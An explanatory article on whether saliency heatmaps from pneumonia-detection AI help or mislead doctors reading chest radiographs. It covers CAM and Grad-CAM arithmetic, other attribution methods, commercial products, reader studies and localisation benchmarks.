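# Saliency heatmaps on chest radiographs: do they help radiologists detect pneumonia or mislead them?

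## What are heatmaps on chest radiographs, and what are they meant to do for the reader?

A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay on a chest radiograph that shows how strongly each region contributed to a model's output. Warm colours usually mark the regions that contributed most. The model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, usually a neural network, trained on labelled radiographs to give a score for findings such as pneumonia. Doctors see these overlays in commercial software that hospitals run on routine chest radiographs, though some products draw boxes or outlines instead.

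People often confuse two questions about such software: whether doctors read radiographs better with AI than without it, and whether the heatmap adds anything to the AI's answer. Doctors could read better with AI even if the heatmap adds nothing.

### Pneumonia on a radiograph

Air lets X-rays through, so a healthy lung looks mostly dark. When pneumonia fills the air sacs (alveoli) with fluid and inflammatory cells, that part of the lung looks white. Radiologists call an abnormal white area an opacity. Consolidation is an opacity caused by something replacing the air in the alveoli. Many reports also use the looser term "infiltrate". *Guidelines for the use of chest radiographs in community-acquired pneumonia in children* (2017) identifies it as the term on which readers differ most. Bankier (2024), in *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*, gives inconsistent usage as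 one reason for writing new definitions.

None of these words means pneumonia, because the material in the alveoli can be pus, water or blood. A classic sign of consolidation is the air bronchogram, in which air-filled airways appear as dark branches against white lung. According to *Chest imaging using signs, symbols, and naturalistic images* (2019), pneumonia can cause this sign, but so can oedema, infarction, bleeding, inhaled material and injury.

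Heart failure is often confused with pneumonia in older patients. Pressure builds up in the veins of the lung, and fluid leaks into the lung tissue and eventually into the alveoli (pulmonary oedema). *Geriatric Chest Imaging* (2013) lists the signs of heart failure: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and Kerley B lines, which are short thin lines near the lung's edge. But a 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic imaging modalities in Dyspnoea and suspected acute heart failure*, found that chest radiography detected only about 65% of acute cases. Collapse of part of the lung (atelectasis) also makes it look white, because the air has gone. Loss of volume suggests collapse, though a collapsed lower lobe can also show an air bronchogram, as pneumonia can. One patient may have several of these conditions at once.

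Doctors therefore rely on evidence outside the image. Diagnosis usually requires a new opacity and matching symptoms, but *Rational Use of CT-Scan for the Diagnosis of Pneumonia* (2019) describes those symptoms as neither sensitive nor specific, particularly in the elderly. Black (2016), in *Non-infectious mimics of community-acquired pneumonia*, observes that doctors often consider other diagnoses only after pneumonia treatment has failed.

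Experts disagree about chest radiographs. Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, studied 430 patients with suspected pneumonia in Geneva and Paris. An expert panel later decided who had had pneumonia, using every scan, the laboratory results and how the illness developed. Senior chest radiologists who saw only the radiograph matched the panel in 71 to 75.5% of patients, so they were wrong about a quarter of them or slightly more. Emergency physicians matched it in 63 to 64%, even though they knew the clinical details. Radiologists reading a CT scan, which gives cross-sectional images, matched it in 79 to 90%.

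### What the software puts on the screen

For each finding, the model computes a score, often between 0 and 100, and the software reports the finding if the score is above a threshold set by the manufacturer. It can flag the whole radiograph as suspicious, mark a place on it with an overlay, or do both. A score of 90 means that 90 in 100 such patients have the disease only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes and adjusted them.

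CheXNet, from Stanford University, was an early and well-known model that paired a pneumonia score with a heatmap. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained it on radiographs from a public collection of 112,120, whose labels a program had extracted from written reports. They then compared it with four radiologists on 420 images, using F1, a measure that combines the share of pneumonias found with the share of pneumonia calls that were right. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low, and they partly reflect how little the readers agreed, because the other readers' labels were used as the correct answers.

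The CheXNet heatmap was a class activation map (CAM), computed from the network's last feature maps. Grad-CAM is a closely related method. Rajpurkar and colleagues offered the map both to localise disease and to interpret the network's prediction, and illustrated it with six radiographs that the network had classified correctly as showing disease. No doctor in the study used the map, so the comparison with radiologists tested only the network's score.

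Commercial products also pair a heatmap with a score, but the format varies. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a South Korean hospital that has used Lunit INSIGHT CXR on all adult chest radiographs since March 2020. Version 2 displayed a colour heatmap with one overall abnormality score. Version 3, which replaced it a year later, displayed a greyscale heatmap with a separate score for each finding. The heatmap showed only findings above a cutoff of 0.15, and doctors had to scroll down from the original radiograph to see it on a separate image. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) evaluated a later release of version 3, which still gives a heatmap or greyscale map with scores from 0 to 100.

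Other current products draw boxes. The French company Gleamer makes ChestView US for radiologists and emergency physicians. According to a summary from the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2025), the software draws a dotted box around a possible finding and a solid box where its confidence passes a stricter threshold. It lists the findings above the image, or prints a notice if it detects none. hChestXR, a Turkish product, shows coloured boxes with a score from 1 to 100 and hides every score of 50 or below. One Japanese model in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) draws boxes around lung opacities without naming the type of abnormality.

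Some AI products alert doctors to suspicious studies without marking a location on the image. Annalise Enterprise, which does not cover pneumonia, moves these studies up the doctor's worklist, and its approved use excludes directing attention to parts of an image (FDA, 2025).

A box and a heatmap may also be produced differently. A saliency heatmap is computed from a classifier after it has made its prediction, and that classifier may have been trained only on whether each image was labeled "pneumonia". A supervised localization map comes from a model trained on lesion outlines or boxes, so it is a prediction of where the disease lies, not an explanation of a separate score. Users cannot always find out which kind they have. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, tested hChestXR in the Turkish hospital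 that uses it and report that the manufacturer does not disclose details of its architecture and training data.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Damar and Yaman compared the software's findings with CT in 920 emergency patients who had a radiograph and a CT scan within four hours of each other. The counts for consolidation or infiltration were as follows.

| | Present on CT | Absent on CT |
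|---|---:|---:|
| AI positive | 186 | 36 |
| AI negative | 63 | 635 |
| Total | 249 | 671 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased: 186 of 249, or 74.7%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy: 635 of 671, or 94.6%. "Healthy" here means only free of this finding. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 84.7%. A reader who called all 920 radiographs clear would miss every consolidation but still score 73% on plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, compared with 50% on balanced accuracy.

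These measures depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Damar and Yaman could not calculate it because the software hid the lower scores. For ChestView US, Gleamer reported an AUROC of 0.952 for consolidation. The same model had a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 94.6% at the threshold for dotted boxes, compared with 61.0% and 98.5% at the threshold for solid boxes. A doctor who acted only on solid boxes would therefore be relying on a much lower sensitivity than the AUROC suggests.

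All these numbers also depend on who decided which patients were ill. Hofmeister and colleagues' network reached an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out images from public collections, where the labels came from radiologists' routine reports. On a second group of patients, judged against the expert panel's diagnoses, it reached 0.74. The change in reference diagnosis is probably not the only reason for the drop, since the second group came from different hospitals and about 60% of its radiographs showed bedridden patients, who are harder to image well. Still, a model trained to reproduce radiologists' reports will score better when it is also tested against such reports. Damar and Yaman used CT as the reference, which is stricter, but their category included bruised lung as well as pneumonia, so their figures show how well a finding was detected rather than how well an infection was diagnosed.

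### Three jobs for one overlay

The most modest use of a heatmap is to direct the eye. A tired reader may overlook a faint opacity behind the heart, and a patch of colour there prompts a second look. Doctors report using overlays this way. Of the 91 who completed the survey by Shin and colleagues, 69% said they mainly consulted the location of the lesion, and 75% said they consulted the AI to lower the risk of missing something. Innolitics' *qXR-Detect* (2026), a record of a product cleared in January 2026, reproduces the US rule for this class of device, which covers software that marks or highlights parts of an image to direct clinicians' attention. For this purpose, the mark only has to fall on the lesion, however the model arrived at its score.

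A heatmap can also be used to justify the AI's answer. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, 88" and colour over a white patch in the lung has some reason to accept the score. For this purpose, the map must also be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computed. A map is plausible if it looks convincing to a person, but a plausible map can be unfaithful.

The most ambitious use of a heatmap is to warn the doctor that the model may be wrong. If the colour sits on a shoulder or on a metal marker at the edge of the film, the doctor should suspect that the model has relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. This works only if the maps for wrong answers look different from the maps for right ones.

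A heatmap can help a doctor find an abnormality without helping her identify what it is. Suppose a woman of 82 arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Her heart is failing, and fluid has collected in both lungs, most visibly at the base of the right one. The AI returns a score of 88 for pneumonia, with a heatmap that highlights the right base. The junior doctor now notices an opacity there that she had missed. The AI's diagnosis is wrong, but she can't tell this from the heatmap, because an infection in the same place could have produced the same highlighting. If she takes the heatmap as confirmation of pneumonia, she may prescribe antibiotics and delay treatment for the heart.

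Conversely, a correct answer can come with a misplaced map. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) includes a radiograph on which the network correctly identified both pneumonia and fluid around the lung. The colour for pneumonia was in the right area, but the colour for the fluid was not where the disease would be expected. A doctor who treated the misplaced map as a warning would have rejected a correct answer. One example cannot show how often this happens.

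### Three ways of reading

Researchers test how heatmaps affect clinicians through reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same set of images under different conditions. In unaided reading, they have no AI. In AI-only reading, they see the AI's answer, such as a score or a flag, but no heatmap. In AI-plus-heatmap reading, they see both.

A study can isolate the heatmap's effect only by comparing reading with the AI's answer alone to reading with the answer plus a heatmap, using the same model, scores and images. Comparing either condition with unaided reading measures the effect of the AI's answer, alone or combined with the heatmap. An average across all cases can still hide harm, because a heatmap that makes readers more willing to follow the AI will help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. Researchers therefore need to report those cases separately.

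Neither performance figures for the AI alone nor calculations that combine independent readings can replace such a study. Damar and Yaman calculated that counting a finding as present whenever either the software or their emergency physician reported it would raise sensitivity across eight findings from the physician's 62% to 90%, with some loss of specificity. But the physician never saw the software's output, and a doctor who does see it may ignore a correct mark or accept a false one.

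According to the FDA's summary of Gleamer's reader study, radiologists and emergency physicians read 240 cases with and without ChestView US, at least a month apart. With the software, AUROC for consolidation rose by 0.059 for radiologists and 0.099 for emergency physicians. The aided readers saw both the list of findings and the boxes, so the study could not separate the effect of the boxes from that of the list. The US rule for these devices requires evidence that the software improves readers' performance, but it does not require manufacturers to measure how much the overlay contributes.

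## How is a heatmap computed from a pneumonia classifier?

The CheXNet heatmap comes out of the same arithmetic as the pneumonia score, so it is easiest to follow the two together.

### From radiograph to score

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, then slides more filters over the results, and so on for many layers. Each filter in the last layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern is present. The network learns these patterns in training, and they may not match anything a radiologist would name. CheXNet is a DenseNet-121, a common network design with 121 layers. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained the same design on the same public collection. Their network computes 1,024 feature maps, each a 10 × 10 grid, from an image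 320 pixels wide.

Three short steps turn these grids into an answer. Global average pooling replaces each feature map Aₖ with its mean, Fₖ. A linear layer multiplies each mean by a weight wₖ, adds up the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

z = Σₖ wₖFₖ + b

Finally, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z to a number between 0 and 1, which the software can show as 0 to 100. In the formulas below, "score" means z, the input to the sigmoid.

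A pattern counts towards pneumonia if its weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative. A network that reports several findings has a separate set of weights for each but applies them all to the same feature maps, so Chapagai and colleagues could produce heatmaps for all 14 of their findings from one pass over the image.

Averaging discards position, so a pattern raises the mean by the same amount whether it appears at the base of the right lung or on the shoulder.

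### The class activation map

The class activation map (CAM) puts position back. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, proposed applying the weights to the feature maps before averaging them:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v)

Here u and v are the row and column of a grid cell. M is positive where patterns that count towards pneumonia outweigh those that count against it, and negative where the reverse is true. Rajpurkar and colleagues used this formula for CheXNet.

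Suppose the grid has H rows and W columns. Each mean Fₖ is then the sum of Aₖ over all the cells, divided by HW. Putting this into the formula for the score and swapping the order of the two sums gives

z − b = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v) = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ M(u,v)

and so

Σᵤᵥ M(u,v) = HW × (z − b)

The values in the map add up to the number of cells times the difference between the score and its bias. Zhou and colleagues' version is simpler because they summed the feature maps instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero. Chapagai and colleagues give the first version and conclude that the map spatially rearranges evidence that the score already summarizes.

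The map and the score come from the same network, so the map can't independently confirm that the score is right. If the network mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, the score will be high, and the map must distribute that high score somewhere, most likely over the fluid. The map does show where the evidence lies, which the score doesn't. Whether that helps anyone spot errors has to be tested, and Chapagai and colleagues found almost no gain over the network's own confidence.

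### Grad-CAM

CAM works only if the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of several well-known networks and retrain them, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 percentage points of classification accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by using gradients. A gradient measures how much the score would change if one number in a feature map changed slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight:

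αₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

L(u,v) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAₖ(u,v) )

For a network like CheXNet, the two methods agree. Each cell of Aₖ enters the score only through the mean Fₖ, which has weight wₖ, so the gradient is wₖ/HW at every cell. The average of these identical gradients is also wₖ/HW. Substituting it gives

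L(u,v) = ReLU( M(u,v) ) / HW

The Grad-CAM map is the CAM without its negative values, divided by a constant, HW, that has no effect once the software scales the colours. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by HW, the two maps differed by at most 0.000015, where the highest value was about 31.

In networks with more complicated final layers, the gradients differ from cell to cell and depend on the image. Grad-CAM then approximates the later layers as linear, and the map's values may no longer add up to the score.

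Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because they wanted only the regions that support the chosen class, and because negative regions in photographs probably belong to other objects. Keeping the negative values raised the localization error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from about 60% to 75%. Dropping them therefore makes sense for finding a cat in a photograph that also contains a dog. But in a pneumonia classifier the negative values are evidence against pneumonia, which a doctor deciding whether to believe the score might well want to see.

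### A worked example

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each 2 × 2. The first has a 4 in the top left corner, the second has an 8 in the bottom right, and every other cell is 0. The weights are 1 and −0.5, and the bias is −1.5. The means are 1 and 2, so the score is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −1.5. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of about 18%.

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | CAM | Negatives removed | Scaled to maximum |
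|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The CAM adds up to 0, as the identity requires, since 4 × (−1.5 + 1.5) = 0. The evidence for and against pneumonia cancels out, and the network assigns pneumonia a low probability. The top left corner of the heatmap still appears at full strength, because removing the negatives deleted the evidence against pneumonia and scaling stretched what was left to the top of the colour range.

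The doctor would see the same heatmap, with one corner at full strength and nothing elsewhere, even if the classifier's probability were very different. If the 4 in the first feature map were 40, the probability would be above 99.9%, and if it were 0.4, the probability would be 8%. Keeping the 4 but changing the bias from −1.5 to 1.5 would give 82% without changing any cell of the map.

A display threshold might not hide this map. The Lunit software's cutoff is 15%, so a score of 18% would pass and the doctor would see the highlighted corner.

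### From a coarse grid to a smooth patch of colour

In Chapagai and colleagues' network, each cell of the 10 × 10 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels of the input. On a radiograph 35 cm wide, each cell is 3.5 cm across. CheXNet used smaller images, 224 pixels wide, which give a 7 × 7 grid.

How much the coarse grid matters depends on the disease. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used two collections of chest radiographs with the disease outlined, all reduced to 224 pixels per side. The average pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, covered 709 pixels, less than the 1,024 pixels of one grid cell. In the COVID-19 collection, the outlined area averaged 9,076 pixels, or about nine cells. A coarse grid can therefore show roughly where a large pneumonia lies but can't trace its edge,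 and a small early opacity may fill only part of a cell.

To get a finer grid, Zhou and colleagues removed some of the last layers of a network. The grid went from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14, which improved localization but slightly worsened classification. The map can also be computed from an earlier layer, where the grid is finer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were progressively worse at marking the object, because filters in those layers respond to small local details.

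The software enlarges the grid to cover the radiograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel by blending the nearest cells. This produces the smooth, rounded patches seen in published heatmaps. Detail in their contours finer than a grid cell comes from the interpolation, although it looks like a measurement of the lesion's shape.

The software then has to turn numbers into colours. Methods differ here more than a reader might expect. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a comparison of 13 methods on photographs, took absolute values instead and then stretched each map to run from 0 to 1. A third possibility is to stretch the map with its negative values still in place. Applied to the CAM from the worked example, the three rules give three different pictures:

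| Rule | Top left | Top right and bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drop negatives, divide by maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep negatives, stretch to 0–1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Absolute values, stretch to 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second rule gives a middling colour to corners of the image with no evidence for or against pneumonia. The third shows the strongest evidence against pneumonia as brightly as the strongest evidence for it.

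All three rules scale each map to its own values, so almost every map has an area in the hottest colour, however weak the evidence. Maps therefore can't be compared between patients, or between findings in the same patient. A fixed scale for all patients would avoid this and show weak evidence as pale, but someone would have to choose the scale, and a few extreme cases could make every ordinary map look faint. For their figures, Chapagai and colleagues scaled each map between its 1st and 99.5th percentiles, which stops a few extreme pixels from setting the range but still leaves a hottest region on every map.

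The apparent size of a pneumonia on a heatmap depends partly on the display threshold, which determines how far the colour spreads. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15%. A region at 18% of the maximum would be kept only under the 15% threshold.

### Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP

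Other methods assign importance to the radiograph's pixels or patches without going through the last feature maps. They take longer to compute but don't depend on a 10 × 10 grid.

Integrated Gradients starts from the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. A plain gradient can miss important pixels, because the output may have levelled off: if a white patch has already pushed the probability close to 1, making it slightly whiter changes nothing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore fade the image in from a baseline x′, usually a black image, and add up the gradients along the way:

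IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In practice, integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The values for all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the radiograph and the output for the baseline. Each pixel's value is multiplied by the difference between that pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, even if it affected the network's output. The method therefore favours white opacities over dark lung. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that theirs is the only method that meets a few reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four different sets of requirements.

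LIME treats the network as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They grey out random combinations of patches, record the network's output for each altered image, and fit a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to images close to the original. Each patch's coefficient is its importance. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each radiograph and replaced the hidden patches with zeros. The method depends on meaningful patches, and *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports from work with medical images that LIME is biased towards sharp boundaries and that noise can change the patches greatly. Pneumonia often has blurred edges, so a patch boundary may cut through it. LIME also can't represent influences that don't belong to a particular patch. Ribeiro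 and colleagues give the example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The overall exposure of a radiograph would be a similar case.

SHAP borrows from game theory the problem of dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as players and the model's output as the payout. They add the parts one at a time, note how much each changes the output, and average over all possible orders. For n parts, the value of part i is

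φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other parts. The values add up to the model's output minus its average output. There are far too many sets to try for an image, so programs estimate the values from samples, often assuming that the parts are independent, which neighbouring pixels plainly aren't. Chapagai and colleagues drew 100 samples per map and used 50 other radiographs as the background for comparison. Lundberg and Lee proved that only these values satisfy three natural requirements, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open what f(S) should be when parts of the image are missing. A black patch, a grey patch and a patch from another patient give different answers.

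Sound methods can also disagree for reasons other than sampling. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, while averaging over the orders in which the inputs can change, as SHAP does, gives each input half. They call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

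Integrated Gradients and SHAP assign values that add up to the model's output minus a reference value. Like CAM, they don't show whether that output is correct. LIME's coefficients need not add up in this way, but they also describe only how the model responds, not whether its output is correct.

### Why Grad-CAM suits vision transformers less well

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. They cut the image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens. Chapagai and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, which divided each radiograph into 20 × 20 patches and added one extra token, the class token, from which the last layer computed the scores.

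This design loses CAM's exactness because its score is not a weighted average over positions, so a heatmap need not add up to the score. After many rounds of mixing, the token that initially represented the right lung base also contains information from elsewhere in the image, so colouring the right lung base according to that token may be misleading.

There is also no obvious layer to use. The last layer uses only the class token, so the final patch tokens have no effect on the score and their gradients are zero. Programmers therefore have to use an earlier point in the model. Chapagai and colleagues took the tokens just before the last round of attention, while Cedro and Chlebus used a different normalization layer in the last block. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six possible places within a single block, and the choice changes what the heatmap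 means. Most of the 175 papers it examined, all of which had applied Grad-CAM or similar methods to these models, did not fully explain how they had done so.

When Nishankar and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a standard vision transformer, the map's peak still usually fell on or near the main object in a photograph, but small changes to the image altered the map about seven times as much as they did for a convolutional network. On chest radiographs, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately on this measure (correlations of 0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both (0.08 to 0.22).

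One alternative is to display the attention itself. Attention rollout multiplies the attention grids of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the class token. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that this method has no firm theoretical basis. It also doesn't depend on the finding, so the maps for pneumonia and for an enlarged heart would be identical. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) used a version that first weights the attention by the gradients for the chosen finding. When they removed the highlighted patches one after another, the model's confidence fell faster than with Grad-CAM, so these maps were more faithful for pneumothorax.

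### Maps from models trained on outlines

All the methods so far are applied to a classifier that has already been trained. A supervised localization map instead comes from a model trained on boxes or outlines drawn by radiologists. Such a model may give a probability for every pixel, and software can colour these probabilities exactly like a Grad-CAM map.

The difference matters when a classifier has learned a shortcut. If it relies on a metal marker at the edge of the film, a faithful Grad-CAM map should colour the marker. A separate model trained on outlines would probably colour a patch of lung or nothing at all, so the doctor would see no sign of the problem. But the supervised map is better at directing the eye to an opacity, because its model was trained to mark disease. Zhou and colleagues compared related networks on photographs in 2015. The version trained on boxes failed to locate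 the object in 26.7% of images, compared with 42.9% for CAM.

The distinction is less clear in some systems. A detector can give each box a pneumonia score and use the highest one as the score for the whole image. The image's score then comes from that box, but the box still doesn't show which features inside it led to the score.

Researchers often use classifier-derived maps partly because outlines take a long time to produce. A program can extract labels from written reports for 100,000 radiographs, but a radiologist has to draw each box by hand. Chapagai and colleagues tested their models on 21,834 radiographs at the training hospital, of which 171 had a hand-drawn box.

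Many commercial products may use supervised maps, but the display alone doesn't show which method produced it. A box may come from a detector, or it may be drawn around the hottest part of a CAM, as Zhou and colleagues did. A coloured cloud could be either a Grad-CAM heatmap or a map of predicted outlines. Manufacturers don't always explain the method. The maker of hChestXR withholds design details, so a doctor using that product can't know whether a coloured box shows what drove the score or where a second model expects disease to be.

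## How accurate and stable are heatmaps?

Researchers measure a heatmap's accuracy by comparing it with outlines of the disease that radiologists draw by hand. They also check stability, for instance whether the map highlights the same areas after the network is retrained. Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks, and only some concern pneumonia.

### Hit rate and overlap

The hit rate is the share of findings for which the hottest point of the map lies inside the region an expert marked. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the expert's region and the region the software colours, divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a radiologist outlines a consolidation of 1,000 pixels and the software colours 4,000 pixels, 800 of them inside the outline, the two regions cover 1,000 + 4,000 − 800 = 4,200 pixels. The IoU is then 800/4,200, or 0.19, but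 the same map counts as a hit if its hottest pixel is one of the 800.

IoU is low for maps much larger than the lesion, even when they cover most of it. A map four times the lesion's size that covers 80% of it has an IoU of about 0.19, and full coverage would raise that only to 0.25. IoU also changes with the threshold at which the software stops colouring. The hit rate doesn't depend on the map's size, but a high score is easy to get when the target is large, since a point near the middle of the chest will land on almost any enlarged heart. Neither number means much without a comparison, such as the score of another radiologist or of a map made without using the patient's radiograph.

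### Heatmaps against radiologists

In 2022, researchers at Stanford University introduced CheXlocalize, a set of outlines for ten findings on chest radiographs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on a test set of 668 images. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers scored this second group against the reference to set a human benchmark for the heatmaps.

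The researchers tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which hides one part of the image at a time and records how the score changes. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three convolutional networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4) and the other four methods on DenseNet-121 only. Each map was an average over several trained versions of the network. Maps from a single version had a lower IoU for all ten findings.

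Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for IoU and 66% for hit rate. Localization could be poor even when detection was very good. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. These comparisons cover only findings that were present and that the network had reported, so they don't measure the accuracy of maps for wrong answers. A 2026 test by Chapagai and colleagues on the same kind of images found a similar gap, with hit rates of at most 0.575 for Grad-CAM and 0.888 for radiologists.

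CheXlocalize has no outlines for pneumonia because the researchers excluded it as a clinical diagnosis. The nearest substitutes, consolidation and the broader category of airspace opacity, are not specific to pneumonia, so a good score on either shows only that a heatmap highlights the white area.

For consolidation, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than double that of the second group of radiologists, although its hit rate was not significantly better. The only other finding on which it beat them on IoU was atelectasis, and on airspace opacity it beat them on neither measure. Qiu (2026) reports in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* that, across the findings, the second group drew tighter outlines than the first, with a median area only 68% as large. This may help explain the consolidation result. Consolidation often has blurred edges, and a large, smooth heatmap patch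 may match the first group's generous outline better than the second group's tight outline does. The result is therefore weak evidence that the software locates consolidation better than radiologists do.

Heatmap accuracy depended heavily on the lesion's size and shape. In the Stanford researchers' regressions, IoU was about 0.57 higher for the largest lesions of a given kind than for the smallest. It was 0.42 lower for the most elongated lesions than for the most compact, and 0.26 lower for those with the most irregular outlines than for those with the most regular. The number of separate patches had no clear effect on IoU, though a radiologist who looked through the maps noticed that they often merged several patches into one. Grad-CAM thus locates a pneumonia that fills a whole lobe more accurately than a small or streaky one, although a tired reader most needs help with the small one.

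The researchers also found that maps overlapped the disease better when the network was more confident. This held for all ten findings, but the rank correlation over all 2,365 cases was a modest 0.285. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because the researchers blanked the map whenever the network's probability fell below a cutoff, and a blank map has an IoU of zero wherever there is disease. Among findings that were present and reported, higher confidence was associated with more hits for only four of the ten, so a high probability is weak evidence that the heatmap marks the right place.

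### Heatmaps against pneumonia boxes

For pneumonia, researchers mostly use boxes that radiologists drew for a 2018 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) explains that the boxes surround opacities suspicious for pneumonia, not confirmed infections. More than 1,400 teams entered the competition, and the paper cites their low scores as a sign of how hard it is to localize pneumonia consistently.

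*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on these boxes and on outlines of pneumothorax. It treated each pixel as a separate yes-or-no answer. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the box, and recall is the share of the box that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines the two over all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing a single cutoff for what counts as highlighted.

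They added two comparisons. The first was a supervised localization map, produced by a network trained directly on the boxes or outlines. The second was a single image made by averaging all the expert boxes or outlines in the training and validation images, used unchanged for every patient.

| Source of the map | AUPRC, pneumonia boxes | AUPRC, pneumothorax outlines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network trained on boxes or outlines | 0.596 | 0.404 |
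| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.519 | 0.224 |
| Same average picture for every patient | 0.465 | 0.142 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.160 | 0.024 |

XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels. Of the eight methods tested, only XRAI located pneumonia more accurately than the average picture, which marks where pneumonia usually occurs and is the same for every patient. The other seven, including Grad-CAM, were less accurate. The average picture is no use to a doctor, but its score shows how accurate a heatmap can appear simply by highlighting the usual locations.

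Qiu removed that credit in a different way. He drew a box around the hottest part of each map and placed same-sized copies at a shifted position, at a random position and at the centre of the image. Maps passed for a finding only if their original boxes overlapped the expert's boxes significantly more often than the best of the three alternatives did. An IoU of at least 0.1, a lenient threshold, counted as overlap. The radiographs came from the public collection used to train CheXNet, which includes 984 hand-drawn boxes for eight findings. One finding, an enlarged heart, dropped out because a fixed central box always overlapped the expert's box.

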